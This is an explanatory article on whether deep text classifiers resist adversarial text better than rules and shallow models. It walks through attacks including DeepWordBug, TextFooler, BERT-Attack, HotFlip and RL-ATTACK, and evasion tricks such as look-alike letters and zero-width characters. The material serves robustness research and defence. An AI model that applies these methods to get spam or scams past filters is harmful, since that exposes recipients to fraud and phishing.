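# Are deep text classifiers harder to fool than rules and shallow models?

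## Text classifiers, altered inputs and how robustness is measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or legitimate mail, or a favourable or unfavourable film review. Email providers, phone apps and social platforms run classifiers on far more messages than their staff could read. The Hacker News' *Defense Against Spam and Malicious Emails* (2023) names Gmail and YouTube among the services that rely on classifiers to catch phishing, scams and inappropriate comments. Some senders change the spelling or wording of a blocked message until it passes. Researchers disagree about whether deep neural networks withstand such changes better than keyword rules or simple statistical models do.

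Such changes are common in practice. Google (2023) lists three that senders use against its classifiers: homoglyphs (characters from another script that look like the usual letters), invisible characters, and keyword stuffing (padding a message with chosen words). Platforms also use classifiers to moderate content, either to screen posts before a person looks at them or to act with no person involved. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, point out that people whose posts are rejected have a motive and an opportunity to experiment with the filter.

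Commercial spam filters can fail badly on altered messages. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, sent spam from a newly registered SIM card to phones running three commercial filtering apps. The best app, Mezo, flagged 89.6% of the original spam but 41.2% after the researchers swapped in look-alike letters. An operator choosing between a cheap list of rules and an expensive neural network therefore needs to know whether the network is harder to fool or only more accurate on unaltered text.

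### Four kinds of classifier

Take the message "Congratulations, you have won a free prize, reply today to claim it."

A rule-based filter consists of conditions that a person wrote. One rule might label a message as spam if it contains at least two words from a list that includes "won", "free", "prize" and "claim". This message contains all four, so the filter blocks it. The rest of the message doesn't affect the outcome. The spelling "pr1ze" does not match unless someone has added it to the list.

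A shallow model learns the importance of words from labelled examples. The program first counts how often each word in its vocabulary appears in the message, for example "free" once, "prize" once and "meeting" zero times. These counts are called a bag of words, and they discard word order. A linear model, such as naive Bayes, logistic regression or a linear support vector machine, then multiplies each count by a learned weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. Salman, Ikram and Kaafar (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of SMS Scam Detection Systems*, tested bag of words alongside a variant, TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that occur in few messages.

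Deep models pass the message through several learned layers. The program splits the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each token with a vector, a row of numbers that training adjusts. Later layers combine the vectors. A convolutional network combines neighbouring tokens, so "free prize" can carry a different meaning from "free" and "prize" at opposite ends of a message. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, processes the tokens in order and updates a summary at each step. The LSTM classifier that Przybyła and colleagues built represents each token as 32 numbers, processes the text forwards and backwards, and summarises it in 256 numbers, which a last layer converts into a probability for each class. They trained this network from scratch, so whatever it encodes about English comes from the task's labelled examples, of which there were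 8,694 for rumour detection.

A pretrained transformer such as BERT starts with an advantage here because it learns from a large body of general text before a spam researcher fine-tunes it on labelled spam. Each token's vector also depends on the other tokens in the message, so "free" gets different vectors in "free prize" and "are you free tonight", whereas older word vectors are the same in both.

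Names in the literature do not always match these categories. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) attacks a "bag-of-words" model that averages word vectors and feeds the average to a small two-layer neural network. Like a shallow model, it ignores word order, but it is not the linear word-count model that a spam researcher would usually mean by "bag-of-words".

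### What counts as an altered text

Write f for the classifier, x for a text and y for the label that a reader would give it. Let S(x) be the set of versions of x that keep the label y, with x itself among them. The attacker looks for a text x′ in S(x) such that

f(x′) ≠ y.

Any such x′ is an altered text in the sense used here, also called an adversarial example. Both halves of the definition are necessary. A spam message rewritten as a birthday greeting gets through the filter, but the filter has made no mistake, because the message is no longer spam.

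Researchers have to define S(x) by some mechanical rule. Jia and colleagues give each word of a film review a short list of permitted substitutes and let S(x) contain every combination. In one of their examples, a model correctly classified a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but classified it as positive when "discovered" replaced "found". A review with 45 replaceable words and four substitutes for each has 5⁴⁵ versions, or about 3 × 10³¹. The median review in their collection has 10³¹ versions, which is too many to check individually.

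*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses a different rule. It admits an altered text if its similarity to the original, as computed by a separate language model, is at least 0.84 out of a maximum of 1. Both rules stand in for a reader's judgement, and either can admit a text that a reader would label differently from the original.

Spammers want spam to pass as legitimate and gain nothing when a legitimate message is marked as spam, so many tests, including those on the filtering apps, alter only the spam.

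### Access, recipes and searches

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses this as one criterion for classifying attacks, along with the attacker's goals and capabilities. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model itself, including its parameters, and can compute gradients, which show how strongly each part of the input pushes the answer one way or the other. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the model's outputs. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes two black-box methods. The attacker can send many variants of a text to the model and watch how the output changes, or can train a substitute model, find texts that fool it, and hope that they also fool the target.

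Przybyła and colleagues consider neither extreme realistic for a social platform. Companies rarely publish their filters, but most engineers build on the same few popular designs, so an outsider can guess a good deal about how a filter works. Their tests use a middle setting, which they call grey-box, where the attacker gets the model's label and numerical score for any text, a general description of the design, and the training data.

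How the attacker uses this access matters at least as much. A fixed alteration applies a set rule, such as replacing every "o" with a zero, without querying the model under test. A search attack tries many changes and keeps those that most lower the model's confidence in the right answer. In one search by Przybyła and colleagues, the original sentence began "Despite the hysteria of the left", and an LSTM classified it as propaganda with 94.76% confidence. The attack program tried 26 rewordings. The successful one changed "Despite" to "Given", which led the LSTM to classify the sentence as not propaganda with 54.65% confidence.

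Changes chosen by a search can lower a classifier's accuracy far more than random changes. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, trained an LSTM to tell favourable from unfavourable Yelp reviews. It classified 94.7% of the original reviews correctly, 94.5% after random changes, and 33.2% after changes chosen by a search.

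A good result against fixed alterations is thus weak evidence of robustness. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) reports that a predefined set of changes barely moved the confidence of DistilBERT, a small pretrained model, on the SMS spam messages shown in the paper, but does not treat this as proof that the filter is safe. Fixed alterations can even help a classifier by accident. Salman and colleagues tested one publicly available BERT model that caught 78.3% of the original spam and 89.0% after random letters were inserted. A search for changes that fool that model could not have produced this gain, because it would have left alone the spam the model already missed.

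### Three measures that can disagree

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered texts that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that it still classifies correctly after the attacker has altered them, and a text that it got wrong from the start counts as wrong. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct classifications that the attack overturns. If the attacker leaves the model's original mistakes alone, the three are linked:

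attack success rate = (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy.

In *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025), an attack on 100 texts lowered BERT's accuracy from 48% to 3%. It overturned 45 of the 48 correct answers, a success rate of 93.75%. The 3% accuracy alone doesn't show that BERT misclassified more than half of the texts even before the attack.

Because the success rate divides by clean accuracy, it can put two models in the opposite order from accuracy under attack. Suppose that an attacker tests two models on 1,000 texts each:

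| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Answers overturned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 40% | 550 of 950 | 58% |
| Model B | 80% | 38% | 420 of 800 | 52.5% |

Model A is the more robust by accuracy under attack, since it still gets 400 texts right and B only 380. Model B is the more robust by success rate, since it loses a smaller part of what it had. The filtering apps show the same reversal. Under look-alike letters Mezo fell from 89.6% to 41.2% and a rival, VeroSMS, from 79.3% to 40.4%. Mezo finished ahead, but it lost 54% of its original detections, net, and VeroSMS lost 49%. (The lead at the finish amounts to two or three messages in a test of 300, so it would be rash to call either app the winner.)

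Accuracy under attack and attack success rate suit different purposes. Accuracy under attack measures how much spam a filter stops, which is what its operator needs to know. The success rate is more useful for judging whether a design is brittle, because accuracy under attack favors models that had high clean accuracy to begin with. But the success rate alone can make a useless model look robust. A program that labels everything as spam never changes its answer, so no attack on it succeeds. Tests that contain only spam have a similar flaw, because they don't measure how many legitimate messages a filter flags. Plino, a commercial service that Salman and colleagues also examined, caught 83% of unaltered spam but also flagged 65% of legitimate messages.

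Li and colleagues add the average number of queries an attack sends to the model, reasoning that a model is harder to break in practice when it takes more attempts. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) uses the same four measures.

### Why a failed attack proves little

A defender would most like to know worst-case accuracy, the share of texts x for which the model gives the right answer on every member of S(x). A single altered text that fools the model shows that x is not in that share, but a search examines only a tiny part of S(x) and may miss such a text. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, assuming that the altered texts keep their labels.

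Accuracy under a search attack is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and Jia and colleagues showed how loose it can be by also computing a lower limit. Their method tracks the highest and lowest value that each number inside the network could take over all permitted substitutions, and it certifies a text if even the worst combination of those values leaves the answer correct. They tested it on a convolutional network whose training data included randomly altered film reviews. The network's accuracy under a search attack was 35.2%, but the method certified only 0.3% of the reviews, so the true accuracy under the worst permitted substitutions could lie anywhere between the two. For a network that they had trained to pass this certification, the limits were much closer, at 75.0% and 74.2%.

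A model can also make an attack's search fail without being any harder to fool. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with DeBERTa, a pretrained model, on film reviews. Such a classifier computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing all the raw scores by a small constant before the conversion pushes the top probability close to 100% but keeps the ranking of the classes, so the model gives the same answer to every text and its worst-case accuracy cannot change. Yet its accuracy under an attack named TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%, because the search relies on small drops in confidence and there were hardly any to detect. When the researchers rescaled the scores to sensible values, ran the search on those, and gave the resulting texts to the overconfident model,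 accuracy went back to 17.8%.

Measured robustness also depends on how extensively an attack searches for altered inputs. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tests a document-ranking model against a small search and a larger one, before and after training on altered text. The training appeared to help much more against the small search. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), a new search method lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT further than two earlier attacks had. It also changed nearly twice as many words, so some of the extra drop in accuracy may come from being allowed to change more words rather than from a better search.

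This makes models hard to compare. Model A's 40% and model B's 38% are both upper bounds, and a stronger search might lower A's figure to 10% but B's only to 35%.

### Three positions

Some tests support the view that deep models are more robust. In the 2026 SMS tests by Salman and colleagues, BERT still caught 94% to 97% of spam after visible edits such as inserted spaces and swapped letters, while a support vector machine using word counts caught 10% to 18%.

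Others hold that deep models are no harder to fool. The search attack of Kuleshov and colleagues fooled both deep networks and naive Bayes, and the most vulnerable model varied by dataset. Przybyła and colleagues found that large modern language models were often easier to fool than smaller, older ones.

The remaining position is that the tests cannot rank the models at all. Li and colleagues argued that nobody can tell from the reported figures which defence method is better, because published attacks differ too much in the synonyms they allow, the share of words they may change and the number of queries they may send. The same objection applies to comparisons between deep and shallow models whenever the attacks on them differ in these ways.

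## How texts are altered to fool a classifier

Most published attacks on text classifiers follow the same loop. A program finds the words that most affect the classifier's answer, proposes changes to them, discards those that alter the meaning too much, and keeps one that lowers the classifier's confidence in the right answer. It repeats this until the answer changes or it runs out of words. The attacks differ in how they rank the words, where the proposed changes come from and how widely they search. These choices affect how many queries an attack sends, which classifiers it works on and how strange the altered text looks.

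A one-line film review can show the steps: "A dull plot and terrible acting spoil this film." Suppose a classifier labels it negative with 94% confidence and would switch to positive if that confidence fell below 50%. All scores for this review are invented, but the steps are those of the published attacks.

### Misspelling the words that matter

A word-level deep model has a vector for each word in a fixed vocabulary and a single "unknown" vector for everything else. A person reads "terrble" as "terrible", but the model receives the same vector as it would for any nonsense string. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduces DeepWordBug, an attack that exploits this difference. The attacker needs a text, the classifier's scores and a limit on the number of characters to change.

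DeepWordBug first ranks the words. Gao and colleagues tried four scores, each of which compares the classifier's confidence on two versions of the text:

- The replace-1 score compares the whole text with a copy in which "unknown" stands in for the word.
- The head score compares the text up to and including the word with the text that stops just before it.
- The tail score compares the text from the word onwards with the text that starts just after it.
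- The combined score is the head score plus the tail score times a constant, λ.

In the film review, "terrible" has a head score of 0.12 if the classifier's confidence is 90% for "A dull plot and terrible" and 78% for "A dull plot and". Its tail score is 0.27 if the confidence is 91% for "terrible acting spoil this film" and 64% for "acting spoil this film". With λ = 1, the combined score is 0.39.

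The program then goes down the ranking and misspells each word by swapping two adjacent letters, substituting a random letter, deleting a letter or inserting one. A substitution, deletion or insertion counts as one toward the character limit, and a swap counts as two. The program stops when it reaches the limit, which was 30 in the main tests, and doesn't check whether the classifier's output has already changed. The number of queries therefore grows only in proportion to the length of the text. A misspelling is rarely another real word, because there are about 8 billion strings of seven letters and a typical vocabulary has at most 50,000 words.

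Most of the attack's effect comes from ranking the words. On a collection of news items in four topics, an LSTM's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 89.3% when the program misspelled random words, and to 21.3% when it chose words by tail score. The type of misspelling mattered little, as one would expect if the misspelled words all end up as "unknown".

Spelling correction is the obvious remedy, but how well it works depends on the edit. In one test on the same news items, inserting a letter into each chosen word cut accuracy to 12%, and an automatic corrector brought it back to 82%. When DeepWordBug deleted two letters from each word, the corrector brought accuracy back to only 34%. DeepWordBug's misspellings can also make it harder to get spam past a filter. About 70% of unknown words in the Enron email collection occur in spam, so a misspelling makes a message look more like spam to a model trained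 on that collection. Gao and colleagues found it easier to get legitimate mail flagged than to get spam through.

TextBugger, an attack by Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *TextBugger*, adds a synonym-like option and tests each edit on the classifier before settling on one. It has five edits:

| Edit | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insert | Puts a space inside a word of fewer than six letters | awful → aw ful |
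| Delete | Removes a random letter, but never the first or last | foolish → folish |
| Swap | Exchanges two adjacent inner letters in a word of more than four | foolish → fooilsh |
| Substitute-C | Replaces a letter with a look-alike or a neighbour on the keyboard | foolish → fo0lish |
| Substitute-W | Replaces the word with one of its five nearest neighbours among word vectors | foolish → silly |

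For each important word, the program makes every version that the rules permit, puts each into the text and queries the classifier. The score of an edit is the drop in confidence that it causes:

score = confidence in the right label before the edit − confidence after it.

The program keeps the edit with the highest score and moves to the next word. The attack succeeds when the label changes while a separate model still rates the altered text at least 0.8 similar to the original. If the similarity falls below 0.8, the program stops and the attack fails.

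The white-box version uses gradients to find the important words. The black-box version starts with whole sentences to save queries on long reviews. It submits each sentence separately, ignores those that get a different label from the full review, and sorts the rest by the classifier's confidence. Within each sentence, it then deletes one word at a time and records how far the confidence falls.

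Classifiers react differently to the same edits, so an attacker benefits from testing them. Attacks on Microsoft's and Amazon's sentiment services most often inserted spaces, while those on IBM's most often used look-alike letters. Li and colleagues suggest that ordinary typos are common enough on the web to have their own word vectors, while a spelling like "fo0lish" is more likely to be unknown. One successful alteration included changing "no" to "No".

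TextBugger also becomes much less effective when a spelling checker cleans the text first. On film reviews, its success rate fell from 100% to 20.8% against the Amazon service and from 100% to 32.2% against the Microsoft service. However, the checker undid fewer than a tenth of the whole-word replacements, which is a reason for attackers to use real words.

### TextFooler: replacing words with synonyms

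TextFooler, the attack that overconfident scores disrupted in the tests by Raina and colleagues, uses only correctly spelled words. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) designed it as a black-box attack that relies on the classifier's scores. It takes a text with its correct label and returns either an altered text or a report of failure.

The first step measures the importance of each word by deleting it. Write X for the text, w for the word, and F(X) for the classifier's confidence in the correct label. As long as the deletion leaves the label unchanged, the importance of w is

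I(w) = F(X) − F(X without w).

If the deletion alone changes the label, the program adds the rise in confidence in the new label. With only two classes that rise equals the fall in the old one, so the score doubles. For the film review, the deletions might give these results:

| Deleted word | Confidence in "negative" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| terrible | 71% | 0.23 |
| dull | 80% | 0.14 |
| spoil | 86% | 0.08 |
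| plot | 92% | 0.02 |
| acting | 93% | 0.01 |
| film | 94% | 0.00 |

The program drops "A", "and" and "this" from the ranking, because replacing such words tends to wreck the grammar. It starts with "terrible".

In the second step, TextFooler collects candidate replacements by comparing the vector of "terrible" with that of every other word in its vocabulary. It takes up to 50 words whose cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way, is above 0.7. Ordinary word vectors put opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together because they occur in similar sentences, so Jin and colleagues use vectors that other researchers adjusted to bring synonyms together. Suppose the list contains "awful", "dreadful", "horrific", "frightening", "horror" and "terribly".

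The candidates then go through two filters. The part-of-speech check removes "horror", a noun, and "terribly", an adverb. The similarity check puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and uses a model called the Universal Sentence Encoder to turn the old and new sentences into vectors. It removes the candidate if the vectors are too far apart, which might happen with "frightening acting".

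The program then queries the classifier with the three remaining candidates. The classifier's confidence in "negative" is 95% with "awful", 88% with "dreadful" and 66% with "horrific". None of them changes the label, so the program keeps "horrific", which gives the lowest confidence, and continues from "A dull plot and horrific acting spoil this film."

The next word is "dull", and the filters leave "boring", "drab" and "muted" as replacements. The classifier's confidence in the negative label is 61% with "boring", 46% with "drab" and 31% with "muted", so the last two both change the label. When several candidates do this, TextFooler picks the one whose sentence is most similar to the original, not the one that fools the classifier by the widest margin. If "drab" scores 0.93 on similarity and "muted" 0.88, the result is "A drab plot and horrific acting spoil this film", which the classifier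 labels positive with 54% confidence. The whole attack takes 16 queries: one for the original, nine for the deletions and six for the candidates.

This procedure is greedy, meaning it takes the best option at each word and never goes back. Suppose "muted" would have lowered the confidence to 49% with "terrible" still in place. TextFooler would then have missed a one-word alteration because it started with "terrible".

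Longer texts also take more queries, since the attack queries the classifier once with each word deleted and usually has to replace more words. Against BERT, Jin and colleagues counted an average of 166 queries for film reviews of 20 words, 1,134 for reviews of 215 words and 4,403 for news stories of 885 words.

The published pseudocode for the similarity check compares each candidate sentence with the latest altered version, although the explanation beside it describes a comparison with the original. If candidates are compared only with the latest version, small shifts in meaning could add up to a large one without failing the check.

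### Searching with a population of texts

A genetic algorithm keeps many altered versions of the text, combines the promising ones and randomly changes the results, rather than committing to one replacement at a time. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to film reviews before TextFooler appeared.

Their basic operation, Perturb, replaces one word. It picks the word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours among the word vectors and skipping articles and prepositions. It then finds up to eight near-synonyms within a set distance. A language model, which estimates how likely a word is in a given context, is used to keep the four that fit the surrounding words best. Perturb tries each of the four on the classifier and uses the one that most raises its confidence in the wrong label.

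The full attack runs as follows:

1. It applies Perturb to the original text 60 times, which produces the first generation of 60 versions.
2. It queries the classifier with each version. If one gets the wrong label, the attack has succeeded.
3. Otherwise it copies the best version into the next generation unchanged.
4. It fills the other 59 places with "children". For each child it draws two parents, with better odds for those that came closer to fooling the classifier, and takes each word from one parent or the other at random. It then applies Perturb to the child.
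5. It returns to the second step, for at most 20 generations, and counts the attack as a failure if it has to replace more than 20% of the words.

With the film review, one parent might be "A drab plot and terrible acting spoil this film" and the other "A dull plot and horrific acting ruin this film". Their child could combine "drab" from the first with "horrific" from the second and match TextFooler's result. Another member of the population could have only one replacement, "muted", which TextFooler did not find.

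Alzantot and colleagues measured the benefit of the population by comparing the genetic attack with a greedy one that only applied Perturb repeatedly. The greedy attack succeeded on 52% of film reviews and changed 19% of the words on average, compared with 97% and 14.7% for the genetic attack. In one example, an LSTM classified a review complaining of "terrible acting, terrible plot" as negative with 78% confidence. After both uses of "terrible" were replaced with "horrific" and three other words were changed, it classified the review as positive with 59.8% confidence. One of those changes replaced "considered" with "regarded" in "the one part I considered slightly funny", so the language model does not filter out every awkward phrase.

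The drawback is that the search needs many queries. If the program scores four candidates for each new child and then scores each member of the population, a generation takes about 300 queries and a full run about 6,000. That is practical for an attacker with unlimited access to a copy of the classifier, but probably not for one who has to send every variant through a live spam filter.

### Letting a language model choose the words

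Synonym lists ignore the rest of the sentence, so substitutions drawn from them can read unnaturally. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives an example in which TextFooler changed the favourable sentence "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises." BERT labelled the result negative, but few readers would take it for normal English.

BAE gets its candidate replacements from BERT. BERT was trained on general text, largely by filling in hidden words, so it can predict words that fit a gap without fine-tuning. BAE ranks the words in a text by the effect of deleting each one, much as TextFooler does, then replaces the most important one with a mask, a marker for a missing word. BERT predicts 50 words for the gap. BAE discards those that change the part of speech or lower the sentence's similarity to the original below 0.8, and chooses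 among the rest by TextFooler's rule.

BAE can also insert a new word by placing the mask beside an existing one. It has four modes: replace, insert, do either at each position, or do both. The last mode turned the example above into "This beautiful movie offers many pleasant delights and surprises", which BERT also labelled negative, even though the added words make it more favourable.

When BAE hides a word, BERT has no information about what it meant and may propose a word with the opposite meaning. In "the food was good", "bad" fits the gap left by "good" just as well. BAE relies on the similarity filter to reject such candidates, but a filter that scores whole sentences may not always detect one reversed word. Garg and Ramakrishnan also found that TextFooler sometimes did more damage than BAE's replace mode against a BERT classifier. They suspect that the words BERT proposes don't much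 change the internal vectors of a classifier built from the same model.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) published a similar attack, *BERT-ATTACK*, at about the same time. It masks each word in turn to measure its importance but, unlike the attack above, leaves the text intact when generating candidate replacements. In their example, "I like the cat," "dog" fits as well as "cat" when the last word is hidden, but when the word is visible, BERT tends to propose words related to it. Leaving the text intact also means that BERT needs to process it only once to produce candidates for every position.

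BERT's candidates may still include antonyms, so for reviews the program removes them using a dictionary. It then works down the ranking greedily. When BERT splits a word into several pieces, the program has to combine candidates for each piece and check which combinations form plausible words. With 50 candidates for each of three pieces, that means 125,000 combinations. Przybyła and colleagues switched this step off in their tests because it was far too slow on long documents.

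Against a BERT classifier on film reviews, BERT-Attack needed an average of 454 queries, compared with 1,134 for TextFooler and 6,493 for the genetic attack. BERT-Attack also reduced the classifier's accuracy slightly more than TextFooler did, to 11.4% rather than 13.6%. The genetic attack reduced it to 45.7%, though that figure comes from only 50 reviews. The genetic attack used the most queries but was the least effective, perhaps because it chooses words without first checking whether the classifier depends on them.

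### Following the gradient: HotFlip

All of these attacks can work from scores alone. With white-box access, an attacker can estimate the effect of thousands of changes without trying them. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) does this for models that process text one character at a time.

Such a model receives each character as a row of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the letter. Replacing "r" with "m" means changing the 1 for "r" to 0 and the 0 for "m" to 1. Let J be the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient consists of a slope for every entry in every row, including the entries that are now 0. Each slope tells how fast J would rise if that entry increased slightly. The estimated effect of replacing character a with character b at a given position is therefore

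change in J ≈ (slope for b) − (slope for a).

HotFlip computes this difference for every position and every symbol and picks the largest. The film review has 48 characters, including spaces and the full stop, so an alphabet of 70 symbols allows 48 × 69 = 3,312 single-character replacements. Trying them all would take 3,312 runs of the model, whereas HotFlip needs one run forwards to compute the loss and one backwards to compute the slopes.

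Suppose that at the third letter of "terrible" the slope is −0.4 for "r" and 1.1 for "m". The estimated rise in J from swapping them is 1.1 − (−0.4) = 1.5. J is usually the negative logarithm of the probability of the right label, in which case it starts at −ln 0.94 ≈ 0.06. A rise to 1.56 would mean a probability of about 21%, enough to change the label. But when the program runs the model on "temrible", the probability might be 55%. The estimate can be this far off because it is "first-order", meaning it extends the slope at the starting point in a straight line, and the model's response to a full change of letter usually curves.

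To make several changes, HotFlip uses a beam search. It keeps the ten most promising partly altered texts, recomputes the slopes for each and extends them by another change. In tests, it could change up to 10% of the characters, and it needed to change 4.18% on average to alter the model's answer. In one news item that mentioned "a mood of optimism", changing a single letter to turn "mood" into "mooP" switched the model's answer from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%.

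Gradients are less useful for replacing whole words, because a replacement must keep the meaning and the word with the steepest slope often doesn't. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to have a word vector close to the original word's and the same part of speech. With one or two such replacements, they could fool a word-level convolutional network on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

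An attack's success also depends on how it uses the gradient. When Gao and colleagues chose which words to misspell by the size of the gradient, an LSTM's accuracy fell by an average of 16% of its original value across eight datasets. It fell by 68% when they used their tail score, which needs no gradients. The size of the gradient at a word indicates how sensitive the model is to small shifts in that word's vector, but a misspelling replaces the whole vector.

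HotFlip's main limitation is access. A spammer seldom has a filter's parameters, and a hand-written list of forbidden words has no gradients to compute.

### Paraphrases, added words and hidden characters

Paraphrase attacks rewrite the whole text instead of changing individual words. The best-known system, SCPN, learned from English sentences that a program had translated into Czech and back. According to Przybyła and colleagues, it submits about a dozen rewrites per text without using the classifier's scores. It therefore needs few queries, but it can't improve on a rewrite that almost fools the classifier. On full news articles, its rewrites kept almost none of the original wording.

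An attacker can also leave the text intact and add to it. Keyword stuffing, a trick Google lists, does this with harmless words. On social media, the addition can be a comment below a post, if the classifier takes the post and its comments together as input. Added words don't have to resemble anything in the original, so limits on the share of replaced words don't restrict them. However, a long irrelevant addition may be obvious to readers.

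Replacing letters with look-alike characters changes the text the program receives but looks nearly the same to a reader. TextBugger uses a zero for an "o" in "fo0lish", and a Cyrillic "о" is even harder to spot. Senders can also insert invisible characters. A zero-width space in the middle of "free" doesn't show on the screen, but the string no longer matches "free" in a keyword list. A filter can undo many of these tricks by converting look-alikes to standard letters and removing invisible characters before it classifies the message. This only works for look-alikes that are in the filter's conversion table.

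### Training an attacker on its target

DeepWordBug, TextFooler and BERT-Attack each generate changes in the same way whichever classifier they attack. The more recent *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the way it generates changes to a particular target. It uses BERT to propose words and trains only BERT's last part, about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters. It does this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely.

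During training, the program picks random positions in a text, draws a replacement token for each from BERT's proposals and queries the target classifier. The reward is

r = confidence in the right label before the change − confidence after it.

Training then raises the probability of tokens that received a high reward in that context. The program computes gradients for its own parameters, but it needs only scores from the target, not gradients.

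The attack closely resembles BERT-Attack. It removes or masks each token to find the three with the most influence, then takes the trained model's 40 best proposed replacements for each. It tries these greedily until the label changes or it reaches the query limit.

Chen and colleagues tested RL-ATTACK on sentence pairs, where a BERT classifier has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The attack could change only the second sentence. On one standard collection, it reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2.0% with an average of 13 queries per text. TextFooler reduced it to 4.0% with 60 queries, and BERT-Attack to 5.7% with 16. On two other collections, RL-ATTACK reduced accuracy to less than 1%, with 15 and 16 queries.

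Training accounts for only part of this lead. On one of those other collections, TextFooler left 9.6%, RL-ATTACK with an untrained BERT left 3.0%, and training reduced that to 0.9%. The untrained version probably did better than TextFooler partly because it has fewer restrictions. RL-ATTACK has no grammar check and can use any token in BERT's vocabulary. In one example it replaced a full stop with "g", which turned "people." into "peopleg". Chen and colleagues had also designed a reward for keeping the text similar to the original, but they gave it no weight in these tests.

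The low query counts exclude training, which also queries the target repeatedly. The paper argues that this matters little when the attacker can train on an offline model that takes little compute to run. If the filter is available only through a company's interface, training could take more queries than the attacks themselves.

### Access, queries and kind of change

Query counts from different papers are hard to compare because the texts and targets differ. Przybyła and colleagues ran six of these attacks on the same texts in their BODEGA benchmark. The table gives each attack's average number of queries per text over four classifiers, for single sentences in a propaganda test and for whole news articles. A dash means the benchmark did not include the attack. The averages include failed attempts, so a low count can also mean an attack ran out of options early. On the single sentences, BAE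 changed the classifier's answer in 21% of cases and BERT-Attack in 72%.

| Attack | Access needed | Queries per sentence | Queries per article | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Scores | 27 | 391 | Misspelled words |
| TextBugger | Scores or gradients | – | – | Misspelled words, look-alike letters, neighbouring words |
| TextFooler | Scores | 62 | 793 | Synonyms from word vectors |
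| Genetic attack | Scores | 887 | 1,741 | Synonyms from word vectors, in evolving combinations |
| BAE | Scores | 33 | 589 | Words proposed by BERT, as replacements or insertions |
| BERT-Attack | Scores | 76 | 910 | Words proposed by BERT, as replacements only |
| SCPN | Labels | 12 | 12 | Paraphrase of the whole text |
| HotFlip | Gradients | – | – | Single characters, rarely whole words |
| RL-ATTACK | Scores, also during training | – | – | Any tokens from BERT's vocabulary |

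## The case that deep models resist altered text better

Most published attacks change only a few words of a message. People who expect deep models to withstand such attacks argue that these models depend less on any single word. A deep model can also use the surrounding words, the intact part of a misspelt word, and what it learned about English during pretraining.

Those who make this argument compare deep models with different alternatives. Oyeyemi and Ojo (2023), in *SMS Spam Detection and Classification to Combat Abuse in Telephone Networks*, object to keyword filters because spammers can reword or misspell a message, and they propose BERT as the solution. Their system still uses a list of suspicious phrases to remove obvious spam, then uses BERT to turn the remaining messages into vectors for naive Bayes and other shallow classifiers. The best combination classified 97.31% of ordinary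 test messages correctly, but that figure does not measure its accuracy on altered ones.

In their 2022 study of text-message scams, Salman and colleagues claimed that deep models resist altered text better than shallow ones, but none of the models they trained was a keyword list. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared pretrained transformers with several kinds of older models, including deep ones such as LSTMs. Each version of the claim needs its own evidence. If a transformer beats a keyword list, depth may not be the reason, because a shallow model might beat the list too.

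### Context, word pieces and pretraining

The argument from context starts with how a linear model adds up word weights. Consider again the message "Congratulations, you have won a free prize, reply today to claim it." Suppose the weights are 1.2 for "won", 0.9 for "free", 1.5 for "prize", 0.8 for "claim" and zero for everything else, and the model labels any total above 3 as spam. The message scores 4.4. Misspelling "prize" subtracts 1.5, whatever else the message contains, so the score falls to 2.9 and the message gets through.

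In a deep model, the effect of losing a word depends on the other words. In "You have won a free pr1ze", they make the garbled word easy to guess, and BERT's general training consists largely of predicting hidden words from their neighbours. Its vector for "pr1ze" in this sentence could therefore be close to its vector for "prize". Salman and colleagues conclude from their tests that "context plays a vital role" in both robustness and accuracy. Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, also expected context to give a transformer a clear advantage, but their experiment did not show one.

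Sub-word tokens also help deep models resist altered text. BERT splits an unfamiliar word, such as a misspelling, into smaller pieces that are in its vocabulary instead of treating the whole word as unknown. "Paymentt" might become "payment" and "t", and a slip in the middle of the word might still leave "pay". Oyeyemi and Ojo value this splitting for rare words and for Pidgin English, which a vocabulary of whole standard words would often miss. But if a spammer writes "p a y m e n t", the tokenizer produces seven single letters, none of which carries the word's meaning.

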